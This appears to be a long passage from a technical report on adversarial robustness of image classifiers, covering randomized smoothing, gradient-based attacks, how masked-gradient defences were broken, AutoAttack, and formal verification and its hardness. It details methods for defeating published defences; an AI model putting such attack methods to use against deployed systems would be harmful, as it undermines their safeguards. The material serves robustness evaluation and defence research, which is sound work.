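No one can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower limit with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 copies vote for "cat", using the lower limit brings R down to a little under 1.15. Even when all 100,000 agree, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, and certifying a radius of 8σ would take roughly 10^16 copies.

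Smoothing requires only a good estimate of the vote among noisy copies, and the number of copies needed for a given R/σ does not depend on the number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues criticise noise-based certification because it may take exponentially many noisy copies to find even one that changes the answer. This is a sound objection to using noise to search for adversarial examples of f, but smoothing does not depend on finding one.

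Smoothing lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of test photographs without any attack, and on 49% with a guarantee out to an L2 distance of 0.5. For a guarantee out to 3, they needed σ = 1, which reduced accuracy without an attack to 44% and guaranteed accuracy to 12%. An L2 distance of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness steps.

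Current work still relies on the same theorem. It holds for any f, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that useful guarantees usually require a network trained to cope with noise. Another option is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and also allows the noise level to vary between inputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that work with both images and text.

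Certification still takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 100,000 copies of each, at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and uses a second model to estimate the radius instead. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes for the full certificate that need less computation.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. In practice, g also decides from a limited number of votes and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies per photograph and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified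 robustness does not yet make a model secure, stresses that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.

The guarantee does not apply to the original network f. Suppose f is right on 99% of the noisy copies of x, but wrong at x itself and everywhere within 0.01 of it. Almost none of the noisy copies fall in that small ball, so the vote is still 99% and the certified radius is still 1.16. Anyone who certifies g but then runs f on the plain image, to avoid processing the extra copies, gets the wrong answer even without an attack.

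## How gradient search finds a boundary and when it fails

The slope of a network's scores usually points towards a nearby boundary, which random noise rarely does. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute that slope for all the pixels at once, with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Most of the boundary distances in the earlier sections came from searches that follow this slope, so their accuracy depends on how often such a search finds the nearest boundary.

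### The search step by step

Some gradient searches fix the size of the change and make the network's answer as wrong as possible within it. For this they need an objective f that grows as the answer gets worse. The cross-entropy loss is one choice. Another is the score gap, the highest rival score minus the score of the right answer, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Projected gradient descent, familiar from adversarial training, then repeats a single step, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

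x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η ∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

Here η is the step size and P is the projection back within the limit. With an L2 limit of ε, P scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. With an L-infinity limit, P clips the change to each pixel, and the search usually uses only the signs of the slope. P also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

A classifier with two inputs and three categories can show the search both failing and succeeding. The right category scores 0 everywhere, rival A scores 3x₁ − 3, and rival B scores 10x₂ − 6. The search starts at (0, 0). A overtakes the right category at x₁ = 1 and B overtakes it at x₂ = 0.6, so the boundary distance is 0.6. The search uses the score gap as its objective, takes steps of length 0.3, and may go up to 0.8 from the start.

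At the start, A scores −3 and B scores −6. A is the higher-scoring rival, so the slope of the gap points along x₁. The search moves to (0.3, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0.9, 0), and the projection pulls the last point back to (0.8, 0). The gap there is −0.6 and the slope still points along x₁, so every later step ends at (0.8, 0) again. The search fails even though B's boundary is well inside the limit.

Restarting from random points helps here. The search climbs towards B and succeeds from any point where B's score is already higher than A's. These points make up 28% of the disc of radius 0.8, so five random starts have about an 80% chance of finding the boundary. Another option is to aim the search at each rival in turn. When aimed at B, it reaches the boundary on its second step and crosses it on the third.

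Other methods look for the smallest change that gives a wrong answer. DeepFool, as *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) summarises it, treats the network as linear at the current point, computes the distance to each rival's boundary, and steps towards the nearest one. In the example those distances are 3/3 = 1 for A and 6/10 = 0.6 for B, so DeepFool moves to (0, 0.6) in one step. A real network's scores are not linear, so DeepFool has to repeat the calculation from each new point.

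The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after its inventors, puts the distance into the objective. For a chosen wrong category t it minimises

d(x, x′) + c · max( highest other score at x′ − score of t at x′, 0 )

The second term is a penalty that disappears once t has the highest score. In the example, with B as the target, moving one unit towards B adds 1 to the distance and reduces the penalty by 10c. The search therefore goes to (0, 0.6) and stops if c is above 0.1, but never leaves the starting point if c is below 0.1.

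A fixed-size search can continue past the boundary instead of stopping early. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran one with an L2 limit of 0.5 on a picture of a ship, and it returned a "plane" at a distance of 0.494, although they had found a boundary point only 0.178 away. The directions to these two points differed by only 12.7 degrees, and the straight line from the picture to the distant "plane" crossed the boundary long before its end. Much of the error therefore came from continuing past the boundary, and moving back along the line can correct it.

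### What success and failure prove

A successful search produces an altered image, which proves that a boundary lies within that distance of the original. Anyone can check the result by measuring the change and running the network once. A failed search could mean either that no boundary lies within the limit or that the search went the wrong way, as it did with rival A.

Every distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Likewise, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Further attacks can only lower these bounds, so testers run several and keep the best result for each image.

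Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that this imbalance is inherent in the problem. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. A proposed example is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When no example exists, there is in general no known short proof of that. Choosing weights that make a network robust around even one input is harder still, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. These are worst-case results about networks that encode logic problems, so they don't establish how hard the problem is for a network trained on photographs.

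### How close attacks come to the true minimum

For small networks, a verifier can compute the exact boundary distance, as the next section explains. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used these exact distances to evaluate the Carlini–Wagner attack. They took ten MNIST digits and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits, 90 cases in all. They tested an ordinary network with 72 hidden units and an adversarially trained copy, and measured changes both by L-infinity and by L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.

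| Network and measure | Cases solved | Attack distance, solved cases | Proved minimum | Average gap | Attack distance, all 90 | Shortest found, all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% | 7.55 | 7.49 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% | 8.19 | 8.13 |

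*Average distances. In the unsolved cases the verifier ran out of time, and the last column uses the shortest change it had found by then.*

Where the verifier finished, the attack distance was usually within about 12% of the minimum. The last column does not give proved minimums, because a shorter change might exist in any case that timed out. The time-outs were also not random. In the ordinary network, the attack distances in the 52 unsolved L-infinity cases averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the average for the solved cases. The 11.6% for that network therefore mostly describes the digits closest to the boundary.

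Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the distance the attack found, and for one image of a 9 the attack did badly against nearly every target. The slope at the start led away from the nearest boundary point, as it does in the two-dimensional example. Starting with a small step in the right direction fixed this, but random first steps did not help much. A random start that works 28% of the time in two dimensions is far less likely to work in 784 dimensions.

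Carlini and colleagues also checked whether adversarial training moves the boundary or only makes it harder to find. In the 35 L-infinity cases that the verifier solved for both networks, the average proved distance to the boundary was 0.039 without adversarial training and 0.165 with it. Training had therefore moved the boundary about four times farther away on average, although it moved closer in seven of the 35 cases.

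Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 18 small networks. They ran seven methods on every image, including plain random noise, and kept the shortest change any of them found. On average, this change was 4% longer than the true minimum on MNIST and 2% longer on CIFAR-10. A faster version that took eight hours on one desktop computer did about as well as the full one. A linear formula could also predict the true distance closely from the attack's distance, so they suggested attacks as a less computationally demanding substitute for proofs. But they had to leave out 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases because the verifier didn't finish, and their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

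For larger networks, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead fixed how much each image could change. They then counted the images for which projected gradient descent found no adversarial example within that limit, although one existed.

| Images and L-infinity limit | Wrong without attack | Wrong after gradient search | Wrong in the true worst case | Missed, as a share of correct but vulnerable images |
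|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | 18% to 23% |

*The MNIST networks share one design with 4,804 units, and the CIFAR-10 network has 107,496. The last column is computed from the others.*

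The finding that one search missed 43% of the vulnerable images is compatible with the finding that another's distances were 4% too long. Tjeng and colleagues found that misses were far more common when the true boundary distance was close to the limit. If many images have a boundary just inside the limit, a search that overshoots slightly will fail on all of them. Tjeng and colleagues also ran only one attack, while Marro and Lombardi could choose from seven.

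A verifier could handle the networks in all three comparisons because they were small or specially trained, and none was designed to hinder a gradient search. Attacks can do far worse on networks whose gradients are misleading.

### Slopes that hide a boundary

A defence masks its gradients when following the slope of the loss no longer leads to nearby adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that masking can make a gradient attack fail without making the set of adversarial changes any smaller. In such cases, the attack fails because the gradient no longer points towards the boundary, even though the boundary has not moved.

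It takes very little to cause this. If p_i is the probability that the network gives to category i, z_i its score, and y the right answer, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ℓ = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over all i other than y

Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the probability of a wrong answer. When the network is confident enough in the right answer, a computer rounds these probabilities to zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. For example, the boundary of the first section's rescaled linear classifier is only 4 units away, but a gradient search on this loss cannot move towards it.

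Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network where this had happened. It classified 81% of the test images correctly without an attack and 80% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, so it appeared remarkably robust. Other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant gave the first attack a usable slope without changing any of the network's answers.

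Masked gradients were common among published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had evidence, but no proof, that they worked even against attackers who had the network's weights. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's own design leaves attackers without a useful gradient. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

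| Defence | What spoils the slope | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Pixels become strings of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | The slope changes at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | An image generator first cleans the picture in a long chain of steps | 46% | 9% |

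*All with an L-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The ImageNet figures cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.*

Thermometer encoding shows the mechanism most clearly. With ten levels, pixels of brightness 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. The code changes only when the brightness passes 0.7 and a digit flips, so the slope is zero between flips. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the network forwards, but replaced each abrupt flip with a smooth ramp when they computed the slope. The ramp's slope is slightly wrong everywhere, but it leads in a useful direction, and after enough steps the attack succeeded on every image.

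They dealt with random resizing by averaging the slope over many random draws, so that the search followed the typical network rather than a single draw. The defence's developers had called an attack over many possible draws computationally "impossible". For PixelDefend, they replaced the slope of the cleaning step with a simple approximation. Plain adversarial training was the only CIFAR-10 defence that kept a high accuracy, at 47%. Adding thermometer encoding to it weakened the network, because the encoding blocked the attack used to generate adversarial examples for training.

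Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence obscures its gradients. First, a single-step attack beats one with many steps, although the longer search should do at least as well. Second, attacks that don't use the gradient beat attacks that do. Third, random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. Fourth, allowing larger changes to the image does not make the attack succeed more often. Fifth, an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, even though it could turn any image into a different one.

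These signs are useful when they appear, but their absence is only weak evidence against obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, even though some forms of obfuscation do not produce the signs. A narrow bump like the one in the first section would not produce them either, because every attack would behave normally outside it.

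### AutoAttack

Many of the evaluations that failed in 2018 used a reasonable attack with poorly chosen settings. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically, starting at 2ε. At set intervals, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the objective or if the best value has stopped improving.

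One of the two climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other uses an objective that multiplying the scores cannot disable:

−( z_y − highest rival score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the fraction unchanged because its top and bottom grow by the same factor. AutoAttack applies a version of this objective to nine rival categories in turn, which deals with the problem of rivals A and B. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it doesn't need a slope. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

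Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that don't use randomness. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case, its result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts.

| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Cross-entropy | New objective | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
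|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network of 2018 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| First defence of 2020 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Second defence of 2020 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

*Accuracy that remains after each attack, for three of the 49 networks.*

The three gradient attacks agree closely on the adversarially trained network but differ enormously on the other two. Each of those two defences would have looked excellent to someone who ran only the wrong attack. In the last row, random search beat every gradient attack, which is one of the five signs of a hidden boundary.

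AutoAttack left 93.96% of one MNIST network's answers correct with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and a verifier had proved that at least 93.32% were safe within that limit. The true robust accuracy is between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Few networks have a proof this close to the attack's result, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences.

### A defence that passed the standard test

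A defence from 2024 shows why a minimal test isn't enough. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them to one network together. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then vote under a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the votes so that no single layer or category can dominate, then gives each category its third-highest score. The defence needed no adversarial training, and its published code reached about 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

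It also had a property many people associate with robust networks: following the slope from a blank image towards "cat" produced something that looked like a cat. This seemed to rule out masked gradients, since the slope evidently pointed in a useful direction.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. They then tested the defense's original evaluation by retraining the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and running the attack on this altered network. A sound attack should find the planted examples, but the original evaluation passed only 60% of these tests. When an attack passes this kind of test, a failed search is some evidence of robustness, because the attack could have succeeded on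 a similar network.

| Attack on the defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages the votes instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Slopes also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |
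| Best result for each image, including a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

*Accuracy that remains on 100 test images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The figures vary by about two to four points between runs. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 categories.*

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search and then testing the resulting images on the real defence. If CrossMax had moved the boundary away, these images would not have fooled the defence. None of the techniques was new, and most were in the 2018 study. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now takes persistence more than new ideas, and that gradients that look like a cat are no evidence of robustness.

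Their own first version contained a serious mistake. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some changes were ten times the permitted size. Fort, whose defence they were attacking, found the bug. A successful attack proves that a boundary is near only if the distance is measured correctly, so in the corrected version the attack saves its final images and a separate program measures them.

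### Benchmark scores and images that no longer fit their label

RobustBench, the public ranking that supplied the networks for Salvatore and colleagues' study, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also accepts results from stronger attacks and from attacks designed for a particular defence, because a determined attacker may do better than AutoAttack.

Progress on its best-known task, CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy from about 71% to 73.71% by adversarial training on hundreds of millions of computer-generated pictures. The most robust networks in Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 study also scored over 70%. Accuracy on the same photographs without an attack is close to 100%.

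Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and training set to see how robust accuracy grows with scale. Their fitted curves level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training images. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's fastest processors.

The 90% limit led the researchers to examine the attacked images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled all 2,629, as did GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. They judged 727 of the images invalid because nobody could confidently see the object that the label named. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network, such as a different animal.

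If people labelled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the curves level off. So about 10% of the images no longer fit their label well enough for a typical person to name it. About a third of that 10% isn't due to the attack, because the same people also misread roughly one in eight of the unaltered originals, which are tiny and sometimes unclear. Three labellers from one research team are also a small sample.

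When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The gap remained about 17 points, so most of the network's errors under attack are real.

A successful attack on one of the invalid images still proves that a boundary is near, but that boundary may be in the right place. Hein and Andriushchenko argued this for digits altered until they look like other digits.

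### Why text gives the search less to follow

Unlike pixels, words cannot change by tiny amounts, so no word is just slightly closer to "bad" than "good" is. A text classifier turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute the slope of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that slope ends at a point that corresponds to no text. The nearest real word may be far away, where the slope no longer predicts the loss. Thermometer encoding blocked gradient searches on images in a similar way, but the attacker could replace its steps with a ramp because a slightly brighter pixel is always available.

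It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a text. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while replacing half of its words with synonyms may leave the meaning unchanged. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that the geometric findings come mainly from images and carry over to language only if distance between embeddings is a reasonable measure of similarity.

One advantage of discrete inputs is that the tester can sometimes try every change. A 20-word message and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allow about a million single-word replacements, and running a spam filter on all of them would prove whether any single replacement changes the filter's answer. Two replacements allow about 475 billion combinations, so the tester has to search selectively again, using a gradient that is less reliable for text than for images. A failed search on text is therefore even weaker evidence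 than a failed search on an image that no small change would alter the answer.

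## Proving that no boundary lies nearby

When an attack fails, the boundary may still be close. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a limit on how much the input may change, and tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the network's answer. The proof applies to the network itself, whereas a randomized smoothing certificate covers only a smoothed version of it.

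For each rival category, let f be the correct category's score minus the rival's. The classifier can't choose the rival where f is positive, so a verifier looks for one lower bound on f that holds for every input within the limit. If this bound is above zero for every rival, no decision boundary lies within the limit.

### Bound, tighten, split, repeat

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Negating a range swaps its ends and reverses their signs, and a ReLU raises any negative end to zero. One pass through the layers, starting from the range of each pixel, gives a range for every score.

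Take a single input x between −1 and 1, and

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − x

For x in [−1, 1], the function f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − x always equals 1, because x + 1 is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x + 1) in [0, 2] and −x in [−1, 1], so it puts f(x) in [−1, 3]. That range is correct but too wide to prove that f is positive. To reach the lower end, x would have to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this weakness the dependency problem in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

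Splitting the range of x tightens the bounds. The halves [−1, 0] and [0, 1] each give [0, 2], which still includes zero. Four quarters each give [0.5, 1.5], which proves that f is positive on the whole range. In general, a piece of length h gives [1 − h, 1 + h], so the bounds approach the true value as the pieces shrink.

Four pieces take little computation, but halving the range of each of a digit's 784 pixels would produce about 10^236 boxes. Verifiers therefore try to tighten the bounds on each box before splitting it. One way is to track how each number depends on the input, as well as its range. On [−1, 1] the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x, the two x's cancel, and the bound is exactly 1 without any splitting.

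This works perfectly only when the range of a ReLU's input is all on one side of zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, handle the undecided units by trapping them between two parallel lines. If the input y of a unit can be anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive, then

u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

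Suppose x can now be as low as −2. Then y = x + 1 is between −1 and 2, and both lines have slope 2/3. The lower line gives f(x) ≥ (2/3)(x + 1) − x = (2 − x)/3, which is at least 1/3 on the whole range. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −1. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound, and a slope of 1 raises the bound on f(x) to (x + 1) − x = 1, the true minimum. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten its bounds.

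If the best bound is still below zero, the verifier can split on an undecided unit instead of on the input. In the example, one case has the unit off, so x is below −1 and f(x) = −x lies between 1 and 2. The other case has the unit on, and f(x) = 1. The network is simpler within each case, so the verifier computes new bounds, discards the cases it can now prove safe, and splits the rest again. Splitting on k undecided units can produce up to 2^k cases, but a good bound removes many of them at once. Tjeng and colleagues, whose exact results showed how many vulnerable images a gradient search had missed, used a general-purpose optimisation program to handle these on–off choices.

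The tent function from the first section, which defeats both random tests and gradient searches, is easy to check this way. It has only three ReLU units, and its weights show that they switch at a − d, a and a + d. Splitting on them leaves four cases. The function is a straight line in each, so checking the ends of the lines reveals the peak.

A verifier can also measure the boundary distance. If it proves that a radius of 0.1 is safe and finds an adversarial example at 0.2, the distance is between the two, and the next test is at 0.15. Ten such steps narrow the gap by a factor of about 1,000. A faster but less precise option is to stop before any splitting and accept the radius that the bounds can prove. In Weng and colleagues' tests on small networks, this radius was a third to a half of the exact distance, and their method was more than 10,000 times faster than the exact calculation. It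 also handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds.

### Sound and complete

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound, but it is incomplete because it couldn't prove that f was positive on [−1, 1]. An "unknown" therefore doesn't mean that the network is vulnerable.

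A method can also be complete without being sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for adversarial examples becomes a complete method if it returns "true" whenever the search fails, because it will never find an example that doesn't exist. It isn't sound because it can miss examples that do exist, as happened with the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

Splitting on every undecided unit makes a verifier for ReLU networks both sound and complete in principle. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the developers of the verifier PyRAT say that for ReLU networks it always returns true or false "given enough time". That may be longer than anyone can wait, so a complete verifier with a time limit can still return "unknown".

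### Why no fast method works for every network

A network can encode a logic puzzle, and this is what makes verification hard in general. Let an input of 1 mean "true" and 0 mean "false". The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are false and c is true, and

ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Inputs can also take values in between, so the network needs a penalty for those. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) does the job, because for x between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Now add up one such term for each condition and one penalty for each unknown. The total reaches zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

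Puzzles of this kind, with three unknowns in each condition, are called 3-SAT. They are NP-complete, so a method that always solved them quickly would also solve many other problems, from timetabling to circuit design, for which no one has found such a method. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks, the problem that Marro and Lombardi also studied, is NP-complete too.

Weng and colleagues prove that no fast method can always closely approximate the distance to the boundary, if P ≠ NP (the standard assumption that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems). Suppose the true distance is r₀ and a method certifies a smaller radius r. For a network with n neurons, no fast method can guarantee that r₀/r stays within about ln n. With 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, so on some networks a fast method would certify less than roughly a ninth of the true distance.

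Weng and colleagues' proof that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is hard to approximate starts from another problem that is hard to approximate, covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible. The proof applies only to the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the input. It is also a worst-case result, and on the small networks they tested, their bounds were much closer to the exact distance than the worst case would suggest.

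### One input and four neurons per layer

The puzzle network above has an input for every unknown, and earlier hardness proofs also needed more neurons per layer as the puzzle grew. These proofs therefore don't show that very narrow networks are hard to verify. Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify, because the output either never falls or never rises as the input increases, and the graph of a network with L layers has at most 2L + 2 straight pieces.

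*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that deciding whether a network's output ever reaches zero is NP-complete, even if the network has only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The network can have many layers.

The difficulty is to fit a whole list of true-or-false values into one number. Bournez and colleagues write the number in base 4 and use the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false":

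x = a₁/4 + a₂/16 + a₃/64 + …

With two unknowns, "true, true" is 5/16, "true, false" is 7/16, "false, true" is 13/16 and "false, false" is 15/16. Numbers whose first base-4 digit is 1 are between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 are at 3/4 or above. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump from one digit to the next, but it can change gradually across the gap between the two groups, where there are no valid codes.

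Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes for n unknowns, and the network has to rule them out. It does so by repeating one simple function:

F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least 1/4 but below 1/2; 4x − 3 if x is 3/4 or more; 1 otherwise

If the leading digit is valid, F removes it and moves the others up one place. Otherwise, F returns 1, and the value stays there because F(1) = 1. For example, 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, while 0.6 goes to 1 and stays there. After n repetitions, the result is zero at exactly the 2^n valid codes.

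With n = 30, there are about a billion zeros. Each lies in its own interval of length 4^−30, and outside these intervals the result is exactly 1. The intervals have a combined length of about one billionth, the same as the width of the single tent in the first section. Building the zeros from separate tents would take three ReLU units per zero. The repeated function takes far fewer because each repetition doubles the number of zeros. With its jumps smoothed as described below, it needs only two units per layer and at most 360 in total.

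F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, which a ReLU network can't do, so Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep ramp of width ε. The ramps create stray zeros, each within ε of either a full code or a valid code for fewer than n unknowns. A further stage fills in the missing digits for inputs near the shorter codes, turning them into nearly valid full codes. The stray zeros therefore also represent possible solutions that the network can check.

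The rest of the network checks the conditions of the puzzle. For each condition, it sets a flag to 3/4 and reads the digits of x in turn, moving each one to the back. The first digit that satisfies the condition clears the flag. After the last digit, x is back in its original order, and the network divides the stored value by 4 to make room for the next flag. At the end, the stored value has a base-4 digit of 3 for every failed condition and 0 for every satisfied one.

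In a puzzle with the two conditions "a or not b" and "not a or b", the input 7/16 means that a is true and b is false. It satisfies the first condition and fails the second, so the stored value is 3/4. The input 5/16 satisfies both and gives zero.

Four neurons per layer are enough because three hold the input, the stored flags and the result of the repeated function, and the fourth handles the calculation in progress. The final output is the number of failed conditions plus the result of the repeated function. If the puzzle has a solution, the output is zero at the corresponding input. If it has none, Bournez and colleagues prove that the output is at least one half for every input between 0 and 1. A verifier that could reliably tell zero from one half could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution, so allowing it some imprecision doesn't make the problem easy. Whether two or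 three neurons per layer are enough is still an open question.

A companion paper, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026), extends the hardness result to networks with smooth activation functions and six neurons per layer. It also covers networks that receive their own output as the next input, as when a network controls a machine step by step. With four neurons per layer and no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether the system ever reaches a given set of states.

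### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Like Marro and Lombardi's results, these theorems concern the worst case. They don't rule out a fast method that works on every network trained so far, and the proof by Bournez and colleagues gives no reason to think that training would produce weights like the ones it uses.

Their construction also depends on exact arithmetic. For a puzzle with n unknowns and m conditions, they set the width of the ramps to

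ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)

With 10 unknowns and 40 conditions, this is about 10^−1482, far smaller than any positive number that the standard 64-bit format can represent. The common 32-bit format has only about 1.07 billion numbers between 0 and 1, so a computer can check a small one-input network by running it on all of them. This is infeasible for a photograph with 3,072 colour values, so limited precision doesn't make verification easy in general.

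The theorems do matter when somebody chooses the weights to defeat verification. That person can pick a network from the hard cases, so good results on ordinary networks don't show that verification will work on this one.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers that the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consisted of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit, often of a few minutes or less.

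α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 3,164 problems, somewhat over 90% of the total, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months.

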